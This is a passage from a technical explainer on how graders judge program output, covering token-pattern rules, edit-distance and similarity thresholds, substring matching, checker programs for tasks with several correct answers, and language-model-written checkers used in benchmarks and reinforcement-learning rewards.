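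The 18 programs produced only nine different outputs for the example input. HiPOS accepted the three admissible variants that the existing grader had rejected. Two other outputs gave the average without the label "Average =". They met every rule except the one on similarity in meaning. Poon and colleagues called them partially admissible and said an instructor could lower the threshold or delete the rule. HiPOS rejected the remaining three wrong outputs, of which one lacked the average and two lacked the chart.

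These verdicts matched what the instructor wanted, but the instructor had also chosen the rules, and nine outputs from one exercise are a small test. One rule also looks risky. To accept an average of 33, the instructor required agreement to zero or more decimal places, so a program that printed 33.4 because of a real mistake would presumably have passed too.

### Results from programming classes

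The group's early classroom reports are favourable but contain few figures. *Automatic testing of student programs using token patterns* (Tang, 2011) describes turning the prototype into a working grading system for a programming course and calls the results encouraging. *Enhancing an automated system for assessment of student programs* (Tang, Poon and Yu, 2017) reports a preliminary evaluation in which the improved system could grade more exercises with much less effort.

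*An automated system with a versatile test oracle for assessing student programs* (2022; journal issue January 2023) reports much stronger figures. The system's developers tried a new comparison mechanism in real programming classes and measured both it and the existing one against what instructors considered acceptable.

| | Existing comparison | New comparison |
|---|---|---|
| False-negative error (correct outputs rejected) | 56.4%–64.1% | 0%–0.02% |
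| False-positive error (wrong outputs accepted) | not stated | 0% |
| Accuracy | 25.4%–40.9% | 99.8%–100% |

The abstract doesn't give the number of students or outputs, or define the denominators of its percentages. Under the usual definitions, the figures for the existing comparison conflict. If the comparison rejected at most 64.1% of the correct outputs in any class, it accepted at least 35.9% of them in every class. Its overall accuracy could then have dropped to 25.4% only if it had also accepted about three quarters of the wrong outputs, which is unlikely for a strict comparison.

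The figures are consistent if 64.1% is a share of all outputs and 25.4% is the share of acceptable outputs that passed, which would mean that about 86% of the outputs in that class were acceptable. With either denominator, the existing comparison rejected more than half of the acceptable outputs.

The figures for the new comparison don't quite agree either. Since it made no false passes, its 99.8% accuracy implies that roughly 0.2% of its verdicts were false rejections, ten times the stated maximum of 0.02%. Perhaps one figure has a misplaced decimal point. Even at 0.2%, false rejections would have almost disappeared.

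It's less clear how far this success would carry over to other courses. An instructor who has seen last year's outputs can write rules for the variants that students tend to produce, so a grader will be more accurate on those exercises than on new ones. Accuracy also depends on the outputs in the sample. *Automatic assessment via intelligent analysis of students' program output patterns* had reported an accuracy of only 0.8467 for HiPOS four years earlier. The later mechanism may be better, but the earlier sample may also have contained more unusual variants, which would lower the score.

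The 2022 evaluation also found that about 67% to 96% of students achieved their best result on the first attempt, and that students generally welcomed the new grader. Students may have needed fewer attempts because they no longer had to hunt for a missing space, but the abstract gives no comparable figure for the existing system, so we can't tell how much the new comparison contributed.

### Who writes the rules

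Someone has to write, or at least check, these rules for every exercise. Some older grading systems had instructors write regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns that is easy to get wrong. For example, an instructor might write `(average|mean).*74\.33` to accept either word followed by the right number. With the usual settings, this pattern rejects "Mean" because of its capital letter and accepts the incorrect value 74.339.

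With token patterns, the instructor doesn't have to use the notation, and the default rules save most of the work when they suit the exercise. Checking the rules still takes time because they are set for each token of each test case's reference output. An exercise with ten test cases and a 13-token sentence has 130 tokens. Nearly all can keep their defaults, but the instructor has to notice the few that shouldn't, such as the units in the conversion exercise. Software can also propose rules by generalising from a sample of students' outputs, but the instructor would then have to check that a common mistake in the sample hadn't become a rule.

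Strict comparison makes extra work for both instructors and students. Yu and colleagues note that some instructors write more than a page of format requirements for a simple task so that only one output can be correct. Students then must follow them, and complain when they lose marks over a space. If a course reuses its exercises every year, an hour is probably better spent on matching rules.

Instructors also disagree about some variants, even if they agree on most, and Poon and colleagues acknowledge that universal defaults would work only if all instructors judged by the same criteria. One instructor may accept "aevrage" because the exercise is about arithmetic, while another may want students to check their spelling. Contest judges take the stricter view, and ICPC's rule that a misspelt "impossible" is a wrong answer would rule out Soundex.

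Numeric tolerance is much more widely used than word rules, largely because it takes so little effort. A problem's author chooses one or two numbers and can print them in the problem statement. Word rules are useful when a course exercise asks for output in sentences and the instructor knows the exercise well. Benchmarks with thousands of problems rarely have anyone to look at each one, so their developers need either outputs with almost no wording or a comparison that works without task-specific rules.

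## Edit-distance and other similarity thresholds

A grader that uses a similarity threshold scores how alike the candidate and reference outputs are and accepts the candidate if the score reaches a cut-off. This method needs no task-specific rules, but a wrong answer often looks more like the reference than a correct one does.

### Counting edits

Most such scores start from edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other. It is also called Levenshtein distance, after the Soviet mathematician Vladimir Levenshtein, who introduced it in 1965.

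Suppose a program converts 10 miles to kilometres and should print 16.09. It calculates the whole kilometres and the hundredths separately, then prints 16.9 because it joins them without padding the hundredths with a zero. The edit distance is 1, because deleting the zero from 16.09 gives 16.9.

To find the distance, a program fills in a table. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i characters of the reference and the first j characters of the candidate. Then:

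- D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j, because the only way to reach or leave an empty string is to insert or delete every character.
- Every other D(i, j) is the smallest of D(i−1, j) + 1 (a deletion), D(i, j−1) + 1 (an insertion) and D(i−1, j−1) + c, where c is 0 if the two current characters are equal and 1 if they differ (a substitution).

Here is the table for 16.09 (down the side) and 16.9 (along the top):

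| | empty | 1 | 6 | . | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| . | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In the last cell, both characters are 9, so the program copies the 1 from the cell diagonally above. The edit distance is therefore 1.

For strings of m and n characters, the table has about m × n cells, each taking a fixed amount of work. This is fast for a one-line answer, but two outputs of a million characters each need a trillion cells, or about 17 minutes at a billion cells per second. A grader that stops after a fixed number of edits can avoid most of this work. *Edit Distance Approximation* (Gorbachev, 2026) cites the Landau–Vishkin algorithm, whose running time grows with N + k² for strings of total length N at distance k. With a limit of 100 edits, it would need about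 two million steps instead of a trillion.

No known exact method is substantially faster in every case. The usual explanation was that such a method would disprove the strong exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. OpenAI refuted that conjecture in October 2026, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports, but the conjecture's consequences may still be true. Gorbachev credits Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk with deriving the quadratic limit from a different hypothesis, about finding orthogonal vectors. Zhou's *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) derives it from a newer hypothesis about a special family of logical formulas. Approximating the distance is easier. Also in October 2026, OpenAI announced a randomised method that comes within any chosen percentage of the true distance in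 nearly linear time. A grader could use it on very long outputs, but would risk a wrong verdict when the distance is close to the cut-off.

One edit matters more in a short text than in a long one, so graders usually divide by the length:

similarity = 1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the longer string)

Identical strings score 1, and strings with nothing in common score 0. For 16.09 and 16.9 the similarity is 1 − 1/5, or 0.8.

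### Why no threshold works for the averaging exercise

The reference output of the averaging exercise, "The average of 3 numbers is 74.33", has 33 characters. The table compares it with four outputs, two of them wrong.

| Candidate output | Verdict wanted | Edits | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average of 3 numbers is 74.38 | reject | 1 | 0.97 |
| The average of 3 numbers is 12.50 | reject | 4 | 0.88 |
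| Mean of 3 numbers: 74.3333 | accept | 14 | 0.58 |
| 74.33 is the average of 3 numbers | accept | 19 | 0.42 |

The 14 edits for "Mean of 3 numbers: 74.3333" consist of nine to turn "The average" into "Mean", three to turn " is" into a colon, and two to add the extra digits. Accepting this output requires a threshold of 0.58 or lower, but rejecting 74.38 requires one above 0.97, so no threshold can do both. Even 12.50, which is nowhere near the average of 56, 81 and 86, scores far above both correct variants.

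Moving the threshold can't help when a wrong output ranks above a correct one, because any threshold that accepts the correct output also accepts the wrong one. The developer would have to change how the score is calculated.

The score is misleading here mainly because it gives every character the same weight. The last five characters are the answer and the other 28 are only a label, but edit distance counts a changed digit and a changed letter alike. If a student misspells the label and prints "The aevrage of 3 numbers is 74.33", the two swapped letters count as two edits and the similarity is 0.94, so the harmless typo scores lower than the wrong average.

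Giving digit edits more weight doesn't fix this. Gorbachev describes weighted edit distance, which gives each edit its own weight, partly because some typing errors are more likely than others. Suppose an edit to a digit has weight w and any other edit has weight 1. The wrong average is then at distance w from the reference, while "Mean of 3 numbers: 74.3333" is at distance 12 + 2w, because its two extra digits are also digit edits. However large w is, the correct output remains further from the reference. Counting character edits can't show that 74.3333 and 74.33 are nearly equal, so the grader has to compare them as numbers.

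### Long outputs and gradual drift

The same mistake also lowers the similarity score less as the output grows. If the program prints only the number, 74.38 has a similarity of 0.8 and fails at a threshold of 0.9. Inside the sentence, it scores 0.97 and passes. In a report of 1,000 characters, a single wrong digit leaves a similarity of 0.999.

This is particularly bad for tests that put many questions into one file to defeat guessing. Suppose the expected output is 100 lines, each with a 0 or a 1, for a total of 200 characters including line breaks. At a threshold of 0.95, the grader allows ten edits, so a program can get ten answers wrong and pass. A program that guesses at random gets about half the answers wrong and still scores roughly 0.75 or more, because the line breaks always match.

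A fixed edit allowance avoids this growth but has the opposite fault. The table shows how many edits each rule permits.

| Length of the longer output | Fixed allowance of 2 | Threshold of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 characters | 2 | 0 |
| 33 characters | 2 | 1 |
| 600 characters | 2 | 30 |

With an allowance of two edits, a program that should print 74 can print 12 or any other two-digit number and still pass. The proportional threshold is better here because it requires an exact answer, but on a 600-character receipt it allows 30 wrong digits. The fixed allowance is much safer on the receipt, but harmless differences also repeat in long outputs. Each "Mean" in place of "average" counts as five edits, so even one exceeds the allowance.

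Neither rule is transitive, so A can match B and B can match C even when A is far from C. Changing one digit at a time leads from 74.33 to 74.38, then to 74.88, 78.88 and 88.88. Each step has a similarity of 0.97 within the full sentence. Numeric tolerances allow the same drift in smaller steps. Drift does little harm if the grader always compares output with the original reference. But some teams test a new version of a program against the output of the last accepted version, so four releases in a row could pass and leave the average wrong by more than 14.

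### Edits to whole tokens

The grader can run the same table on tokens instead of characters, so that replacing a word or a number counts as one edit. The reference sentence has seven tokens. Changing 74.33 to either 74.38 or 12.50 is one edit, which gives a similarity of 6/7, or 0.86, so a wrong number no longer gets credit for digits it shares with the right one.

The correct variants score even lower than before. "Mean of 3 numbers: 74.3333" needs five token edits, partly because the colon makes "numbers:" a different token from "numbers". The version that starts with the result also needs five, so both score 2/7, or 0.29. Token edits also penalize "aevrage" as much as "elephant", since both are different tokens from "average". Token edits suit outputs in which each token is a separate answer, while character edits suit text in which a person or device may have misread a letter.

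A grader can therefore use edit distance more effectively by applying it only to the words. It compares the numbers with a numeric tolerance and allows, say, two character edits in each word. This accepts "aevrage" and "mumber" for "numbers", which Soundex rejected because of its first letter. It still rejects "Mean". It also accepts "valid" where the reference has "invalid", so an exercise whose answer is a word needs exact comparison for that word.

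### Where near matches deserve credit

Edit distance works best when small spelling differences come from a known source of noise, such as misread letters. *Scene Text Visual Question Answering* (Biten, Tito and colleagues, 2019) proposed a measure called average normalised Levenshtein similarity (ANLS) for models that answer questions about text in photographs, such as shop signs and price labels. The measure was meant to distinguish a model that looked at the wrong sign from one that chose the right sign but misread a letter.

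ANLS divides the edit distance by the length of the longer string to get NL. An answer scores 1 − NL if NL is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise. When a question has several accepted answers, the best match counts. ANLS is the average score over all questions. Biten and colleagues reason that a model whose answer is half wrong has probably picked the wrong piece of text. *InfographicVQA* (2021), a benchmark of questions about infographics, justifies the threshold on the grounds that a text-recognition error is very unlikely to cause an NL above 0.5. It also converts both strings to lower case before comparing them.

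The cut-off in ANLS only determines when partial credit stops. A misread answer never earns the full point, but its score still depends on its length. For a photograph of a motorway sign, the dataset accepts both "2" and "Exit 2" as the exit number. A model that answers "3" scores 0, but one that answers "Exit 3" scores 0.83 because five of its six characters match. *ViInfographicVQA* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark that also uses a threshold of 0.5, describes ANLS as crediting near matches while penalising semantically incorrect answers, though the penalty can be small, as it is for "Exit 3".

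A program doesn't misread the digits it prints, so if it prints 74.38 instead of 74.33, the calculation is probably wrong. The argument for leniency in ANLS therefore doesn't apply to numbers in program output, though it does apply to labels that a student typed by hand.

Near matches are also useful when a person will review the result. *REASSERT* (White and Krinke, 2020) used neural networks to write assert statements, the lines in a Java test that check a result. White and Krinke counted the token edits between each generated statement and the one a developer had written. Of 18,817 statements from their best model on one dataset, 28% matched exactly and 43% were at most one token away. They considered the extra 15% useful to developers because those statements would be quick to correct. Accepting them automatically would be unsafe, since a single token can turn a check for "true" into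 a check for "false".

The best model and an older one had the same median relative distance, 0.15, but 43% of the best model's statements were within one token of the target, compared with 37% of the older model's. Someone choosing between the two for practical use would learn more from these percentages than from the median.

Partial credit works better still if the unit of comparison is a whole answer. *InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) sets tasks in which a language model runs commands, reads their output and tries again. For database queries, the grader divides the number of records that appear in both outputs by the number that appear in either. A record with one wrong digit earns no credit, however long it is. If the reference has four records and the model returns three of them plus a wrong one, the score is 3/5.

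The grader then multiplies this score by a factor for order, which is 1 if the shared records come in the reference order and 0 if they come in reverse. This makes sense when the question asks for a sorted list, but otherwise a correct query loses credit just for returning the records in a different order.

### Word frequencies

For tasks in Bash, the command language of Linux systems, Yang and colleagues compared the printed text with a measure borrowed from document search. It represents each output as a vector with one entry per distinct word. The entry is the number of times the word occurs, multiplied by a weight that is larger for words found in fewer of the texts. This weighting is called TF-IDF, for term frequency and inverse document frequency. The similarity of two outputs u and v is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

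cosine similarity = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if the outputs share no words. Yang and colleagues calculate the vectors with scikit-learn, a Python library. With default settings, its vectoriser converts text to lower case, splits it at punctuation and drops words of one character, so "74.33" becomes the two words "74" and "33". If it takes its weights from just the two outputs under comparison, the averaging exercise gives these scores:

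| Candidate output | Verdict wanted | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 74.33 is the average of 3 numbers | accept | 1.00 |
| The average of 74.33 numbers is 3 | reject | 1.00 |
| The average of 3 numbers is 74.38 | reject | 0.75 |
| Mean of 3 numbers: 74.3333 | accept | 0.34 |

The measure ignores word order, so it gives a perfect score both to the reversed sentence that edit distance ranked last and to the nonsensical one with the numbers swapped. It also treats "Mean" and "average" as unrelated, and does not treat 3333 after the decimal point as a more precise 33.

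In the Bash tasks, this similarity makes up 34% of the reward. Two other parts, worth 33% each, measure whether the model changed the right files and changed them correctly. A task counts as solved only if the reward is exactly 1. Yang and colleagues say this requires the printed output to match the reference exactly, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. Two outputs with the same words in a different order have a cosine of 1, so a model asked to list files by size could list them in any order and succeed.

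The graded reward also gives wrong answers a lot of credit. Many tasks only ask for information, such as the number of files in a folder. On these tasks, a model that changes no files automatically gets both file-related parts of the reward, so it scores 0.66 even if its answer shares no word with the reference. Yang and colleagues call the weights arbitrary, and they chose a graded reward because all-or-nothing scoring may penalise a capable model too heavily for a small mistake. Their published success rates don't depend on the partial credit, but a model trained on this reward would learn from that credit.

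### Embeddings

Westenfelder, Hemberg and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation*, point out that shared words are a poor test for command output. For a directory that uses one megabyte of disk space, one command might print 1024, counting in kilobytes, and another 1.0M. The outputs share no words, but they give the user the same information.

An embedding is meant to capture such similarities of meaning. A neural network trained on large amounts of text converts each output into a list of numbers, and texts with related meanings tend to get similar lists. The grader then takes the cosine as before. "Mean" and "average" can count as close because they appear in similar contexts in the training text. Westenfelder and colleagues tried both kinds of vector on command output with a cut-off of 0.75. Embeddings recognised 83% of the equivalent pairs, compared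 with 65% for TF-IDF.

At that cut-off, TF-IDF would narrowly accept the wrong average, whose unrounded score is 0.752. Embeddings probably would too, because a network that groups texts by topic tends to give high similarity scores to two sentences about the average of three numbers, even if they end with different numbers. The exact score depends on the network, so a developer who replaces the embedding model has to choose the threshold again.

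The meaning of a threshold also depends on the score and the purpose. Westenfelder and colleagues applied 0.75 to four different similarity measures, although the same number is strict on one scale and lenient on another. With the same embedding model, they used 0.9 for a different purpose, removing training examples that were too similar to the test questions. A sound way to choose a threshold is to collect outputs that people have already marked as right or wrong, including wrong ones that look nearly right, and compare the two groups' scores. If the scores overlap, as in the averaging exercise, any threshold will misclassify some outputs.

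### Fuzzy matching by substring

Some evaluation software does "fuzzy matching" without computing a distance. OpenAI's Evals, an open-source library for testing language models, has a "fuzzy match" template that accepts an answer if it contains the reference answer or the reference answer contains it. Scores from this template aren't comparable with those from an edit-distance threshold, even if a paper calls both fuzzy matching.

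Containment works surprisingly well for the averaging exercise if the instructor stores only "74.33" as the reference. Both correct variants contain that string, and the output ending in 74.38 doesn't. Containment succeeds here, where every threshold failed, because the instructor has specified which part of the sentence matters.

A containment check for "74.33" also accepts 174.33 and 74.339, because each contains that string, and it would accept "The average is not 74.33". A program could pass by printing every number from 0.00 to 100.00. If containment counts in both directions, as in the Evals template, a program can also pass by printing only the digit 7, because "74.33" contains it. Requiring the candidate to contain the reference prevents this. Comparing whole tokens excludes 174.33, but it also excludes the correct 74.3333.

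## Checker programs for tasks with more than one correct output

All the methods so far compare a candidate output with one stored text. But in many tasks, any route, ordering or arrangement that meets certain conditions is correct, so two correct outputs may have little in common. These tasks need a checker program, also called a special judge, to test each output against the conditions.

### Why closeness to one answer fails

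Suppose a program has to find a shortest route from town 1 to the last town on a map. The first line of the input gives the number of towns and the number of roads. Each later line gives the two towns that a road connects and its length in kilometres.

```
6 7
1 2 3
2 3 4
3 6 5
1 4 6
4 5 2
5 6 4
1 6 15
```

The program prints the length of its route, then the towns along it. Two routes tie at 12 km. The reference output happens to contain the one through towns 2 and 3, with "12" on the first line and "1 2 3 6" on the second.

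| Candidate output (two lines) | Edits from the reference | Verdict wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 12 / 1 4 5 6 | 2 | accept |
| 12 / 1 2 5 6 | 1 | reject: no road joins 2 and 5 |
| 11 / 1 2 3 6 | 1 | reject: the route is 12 km long |
| 15 / 1 6 | 5 | reject: a shorter route exists |

Two of the wrong outputs are closer to the reference than the correct one is. A numeric tolerance can't help, because the town numbers are labels, and town 4 is no more similar to town 3 than town 6 is. A comparison that ignores token order would accept "1 3 2 6", which uses a nonexistent road between towns 1 and 3.

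A grader could store both correct routes here, but the number of correct answers often grows too fast to store them all. Wang and colleagues give the example of ordering jobs when some must come before others. With n jobs there can be n! valid orders, which is 3,628,800 for ten jobs.

### A checker for the route task

The following Python program checks any answer to the route task. It assumes that at most one road joins any two towns.

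```python
import sys

def reject(reason):
    print("wrong answer:", reason)
    sys.exit(1)

# 1. Read the input, and the length from the reference output.
data = list(map(int, open("input.txt").read().split()))
n, m = data[0], data[1]
road = {}
for i in range(2, 2 + 3 * m, 3):
    a, b, length = data[i:i + 3]
    road[a, b] = road[b, a] = length
best = int(open("reference.txt").read().split()[0])

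# 2. Parse the candidate output.
try:
    claimed, *route = map(int, open("candidate.txt").read().split())
except ValueError:
    reject("expected a length and a list of towns")

# 3. Test the constraints.
if not route or route[0] != 1 or route[-1] != n:
    reject("the route must lead from town 1 to the last town")
total = 0
for a, b in zip(route, route[1:]):
    if (a, b) not in road:
        reject(f"no road joins {a} and {b}")
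    total += road[a, b]
if total != claimed:
    reject(f"the route is {total} km long, not {claimed}")

# 4. Compare the quality with the reference.
if total > best:
    reject("a shorter route exists")
if total < best:
    print("the reference output is wrong")
    sys.exit(2)
print("accepted")
```

The checker uses only the length from the reference output, not the route. It calculates the length of the candidate's route by adding up the roads. If it relied on the length printed on the first line, a program could print "12" above the 15 km route "1 6" and pass. The output with the correct length, "15 / 1 6", satisfies every constraint and fails only in step 4.

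A valid route shorter than the reference proves that the reference is wrong, so the checker reports a faulty reference instead of marking the program wrong. Wang and colleagues publish a generated checker that does the same for a harder task, in which the program covers squares of a garden with concrete to connect certain squares while destroying as few flowers as possible. However, that checker compares the number of dead flowers with the reference before it tests whether the squares are connected. A program that lays no concrete and reports zero dead flowers therefore gets the verdict meant for a faulty reference. If the checker tested all the constraints first, the program would correctly get "wrong answer".

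How much a checker needs from the reference depends on the task. He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, describe a system in which a language model writes test cases and, where necessary, the function that judges the output. Their instructions to the model contain three examples:

- If a program may print a list in any order, the function sorts both lists and compares them.
- If a program must give directions to the undirected edges of a graph so that no cycle arises, or print "NO" if that is impossible, the function takes the yes or no from the reference. It then tests the candidate's graph against the input.
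- If a program must find two numbers in a given range, one of which divides the other, and such a pair always exists, the function needs only the input.

The same instructions also recommend "set comparison" when order does not matter, as in the first example, but a set ignores repeated values. A function that compares sets would accept "1 1 2" when the answer is "1 2 2". Comparing sorted values would reject it, because sorting keeps the repeats.

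### Random output

Some tasks ask for random output, such as a shuffled deck of cards. A checker can easily confirm that a program printed every card exactly once, but a faulty shuffle can pass that test every time. A common mistake is to swap each card in turn with the card at a random position anywhere in the deck. With three cards, the program chooses one of three positions three times, so there are 27 equally likely sequences of choices. Since 27 isn't divisible by six, the six possible orders can't be equally likely. Three have a probability of 5/27 and the other three 4/27.

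To detect this, the checker has to collect many shuffles and test their distribution. Pearson's chi-squared test compares the observed count O of each order with the expected count E:

χ² = sum of (O − E)² ÷ E over all six orders

For a fair shuffle of three cards, χ² exceeds 20.5 only about once in 1,000 trials, so the checker can use that as its limit. In 6,000 shuffles, each order should come up about 1,000 times. The faulty program prints three of the orders about 1,111 times each and the other three about 889 times each. This gives a χ² of 74, so the checker rejects the program. With only 600 shuffles, the same proportions give 7.4, so the faulty program would usually pass.

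The limit also sets the false rejection rate. If that rate is one in 1,000 per test, a correct program has about a 2% chance of failing at least one of 20 tests, and may pass when the student resubmits it. A higher limit reduces this risk, but the checker then needs more shuffles to catch the same fault.

Equal counts don't prove that the output is random. A program that prints the six orders in rotation gets a perfect χ² of 0. The checker can catch it by counting pairs of successive orders, because the rotation produces only six of the 36 possible pairs.

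An instructor can avoid statistical tests of random output by fixing the seed, the number from which a random generator computes its sequence. Exact match then works, but only for programs that call the same generator in the same way as the reference solution. A correct shuffle that starts from the other end of the deck would produce a different order and fail.

### How many tasks need a checker

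Estimates for contest problems run from about one in seven to one in four. The lower estimate is from Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), who built a system for running and grading generated programs, described in *ScaleBox*. They had a language model, Qwen3-235B, read 34,757 Python problems and flag those for which exact match is unsuitable. It flagged 14.57%, or about 5,060 problems. Of these, 78.26% allow several valid outputs and 21.74% need a numeric tolerance, so problems with several valid outputs make up about 11% of the whole collection.

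He et al. report that 25.4% of the 26,600 problems in their dataset need a special judging function. Wang et al. report that roughly a quarter of Codeforces problems have several solutions.

Part of the difference may come from the definitions. Zheng and colleagues tell the model to look for phrases such as "print any of them" and for signs of decimal answers. He and colleagues warn their model, GPT-4o, that a problem may need a special function even if the statement doesn't say so, and give it a correct solution to study. Their default comparison is also strict, trimming only trailing spaces on each line and blank lines at the end of the output, so a problem that accepts "yes" for "YES" would need a special function too.

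Neither group reports how often its model was wrong about which problems need a checker. Zheng and colleagues later used a different model, DeepSeek-V3.2, on 26,000 problems selected from the same source, and it flagged about 2,800, or 11%. Either the selection or the change of model may explain the drop.

Zheng and colleagues found that exact match rejected 59.01% of the reference solutions to the flagged problems, although these solutions are supposed to be correct. If each problem has about one reference solution, the rejected solutions make up about 8.6% of the full collection.

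Even that may overstate the comparison errors, since a reference solution can also fail because the test is invalid or the solution is wrong. In the later selection, Zheng and colleagues found that the reference solution failed exact match but passed a generated checker for about 1,200 of the 2,800 flagged problems, or 43%. The two percentages come from different selections, so comparing them doesn't show how many of the earlier failures had other causes.

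The other 41% of reference solutions passed exact match, probably in many cases because they broke ties the same way as the program that produced the stored output. In the route task, a program that tries roads in input order would find the route through towns 2 and 3 first. A program that works backwards from town 6 might find the other route. Exact match would accept the first program and reject the second, although both solve the problem.

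### Leaving the tasks out or collecting human answers

The simplest way to avoid these errors is to leave such tasks out, as LiveCodeBench tried to do. Yang, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?*, did the same for TestCase-Eval, a benchmark of 500 Codeforces problems that measures how well language models write tests. They removed every problem with a special judge, then ran ten correct human solutions to each remaining problem and required identical outputs.

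The second step can catch problems that the first one missed, but not all of them. If nine in ten programmers break ties in the same way, ten randomly chosen solutions will all do so about 35% of the time. Excluding problems with several correct answers also changes what a benchmark measures. If they make up roughly a quarter of Codeforces problems, a benchmark without them provides little evidence about performance on tasks where the program has to construct something, such as a schedule or a network.

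AlphaCode, a system for solving contest problems that DeepMind presented in 2022, kept these tasks and relied on human solutions instead of checkers. Its judge ignored case and whitespace and allowed decimals to differ by up to 10⁻⁵. The developers marked a problem as having several answers if human solutions printed at least five distinct outputs for one test case. For these problems, the judge accepted any output that a human solution had printed.

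This approach can reject a correct program with an unusual answer, because a few hundred human solutions can't cover millions of valid orders. It can also accept wrong outputs, because a solution that passed the contest's tests may still have a bug. Wang and colleagues found a submission that passes all the official Codeforces tests for one problem but prints 2 on a newly generated input whose correct answer is 3. If a judge collects outputs from such solutions, one bug can put a wrong answer on the accepted list, and every program with the same bug then passes.

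AlphaCode's developers also created extra tests by altering existing inputs, and kept a new test only if 30 correct solutions printed the same output. This is a sensible safeguard for problems with one answer, but for other problems it discards most of the inputs that have more than one correct output and keeps those on which the solutions happen to agree.

### Checkers written by language models

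A dataset may need thousands of checkers, and each takes an experienced programmer some time to write, so several groups have had language models write them. Their methods differ mainly in how they test a checker before using it.

Wang and colleagues' system first decides whether a problem has several solutions. If it doesn't, the system chooses a standard token or number checker. If it does, the model writes a new checker, and the system runs it with the sample output from the problem statement as both the candidate and the reference. If the checker rejects this output, the model has to revise the checker. This catches some checkers that are too strict, but a checker that accepts everything would pass.

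Zheng and colleagues require a new checker to accept the output of a correct solution and reject an empty or known wrong output. If it fails either test, the model writes another. This removes checkers that accept everything, but a faulty checker can still pass when the output it must reject is empty. For example, a route checker that only looked at the length on the first line would reject an empty output but still accept "12 / 1 6".

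A more demanding test needs wrong outputs that look plausible. *AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) has a model write 40 cases, each with an input, a believable output that may contain a mistake, the reference output and the verdict the checker should reach. The model then writes three checkers, and the system keeps the one that gets the most cases right. Because the model also supplies the expected verdicts, it can make the same mistake in the cases and in all three checkers. For instance, if it overlooks a rule that a route may not use a town twice, none of the 40 verdicts is likely to reveal the mistake.

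Choosing among three checkers helped only slightly in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. On 720 recent Codeforces problems, their complete system rejected 1.2% of correct programs. Without checker selection it rejected 1.4%, a difference within the margin of error. The experiment used GPT-5, and Zhou and colleagues say that selection mainly helps weaker models.

The judging function in He and colleagues' system also affects which tests enter the dataset. The system runs up to eight human solutions on the generated inputs and accepts their outputs as references if two of the solutions agree on more than 90% of the inputs. For a problem with several correct answers, the generated judging function decides whether outputs agree. A function that is too strict can make two correct solutions seem to disagree, so the system may drop the problem, while one that is too lenient can make two solutions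 appear to agree when one of them is wrong.

### How often generated checkers are wrong

Zheng and colleagues compared generated checkers with human-written ones on 27 difficult problems from AetherCode. They sampled up to 20 checkers per problem from each of four models and tested the valid ones on 269 correct and 260 incorrect submissions.

| Model that wrote the checkers | True positive rate | True negative rate | Wrong submissions accepted |
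|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.3% | 86.5% | 13.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 96.3% | 88.5% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 90.0% | 86.5% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 90.3% | 84.2% | 15.8% |

These checkers reject few correct programs, whereas exact match rejected more than half of the reference solutions to flagged problems. But the checkers also accept between one in nine and one in six wrong submissions. If only one submission in ten is correct, fewer than half of the programs that even the best checker accepts would work.

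With only 27 problems, a single bad checker can shift these rates noticeably. There were about ten correct submissions per problem, so one checker that rejected all of them would by itself produce a false rejection rate of 3.7%, the figure for the two best models. The problems were also difficult and needed complicated checking, so the rates are probably worse than for typical tasks.

*CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which looks for faults in Wang and colleagues' generated checkers, distinguishes checkers that are too permissive from those that are too strict. A checker that is too strict may accept only the reference answer even though the task allows others. Wang and colleagues themselves report that their checkers reject correct answers more often than they accept wrong ones.

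Shi and colleagues give an example of a permissive checker. The task is to split a phone number into groups of two or three digits separated by hyphens, so the only correct output for 1234 is "12-34". The checker deletes all spaces, splits the line at the hyphens, tests the length of each group and checks that the joined groups match the original number. It accepts "1 2-34" because it deletes the space. It also accepts "12-34-" because the C++ function that splits the line produces no empty group after a final hyphen. Shi and colleagues' corrected version inspects every character and rejects both outputs.

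On 1,000 problems with special judges, replacing the faulty checkers raised the share of correct submissions accepted from 95.50% to 96.62%, and the share of wrong submissions rejected from 82.08% to 84.04%. Checker errors affected about 1% of the correct submissions and 2% of the wrong ones, much smaller shares than on the 27 AetherCode problems. Shi and colleagues' figures cover a broader sample, but include only the errors that their corrections removed.

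People had to repair the checker or the input validator in fewer than 5% of cases, mostly for hard problems. Checking an answer is usually much easier than finding one, as in the route task, where the checker only adds up a few roads. In some tasks, though, checking is almost as hard as solving the problem. For example, a checker may have to decide whether two large networks have the same structure, or whether shapes intersect when their edges are extremely close.

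### Training with checkers instead of exact match

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether better checking produces a better model. They trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, once with exact match alone and once with generated checkers for the problems that needed them. They measured how often each model solved problems from two versions of LiveCodeBench on the first attempt.

| Training problems | Comparison used for the reward | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
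|---|---|---|---|
| none (original model) | none | 25.09% | 27.21% |
| 1,200 flagged problems | exact match | 27.24% | 27.94% |
| 1,200 flagged problems | with checkers | 33.15% | 32.35% |
| all 26,000 problems | exact match | 37.19% | 34.12% |
| all 26,000 problems | with checkers | 38.17% | 36.03% |

The 1,200 problems are the ones whose reference solutions failed exact match but passed a generated checker. This is the worst case for exact match, because even a copy of the reference solution would have earned no reward. The gain of 5.91 points on version 5 shows how much a model can lose when the reward rejects correct work, but few real training sets consist entirely of such problems.

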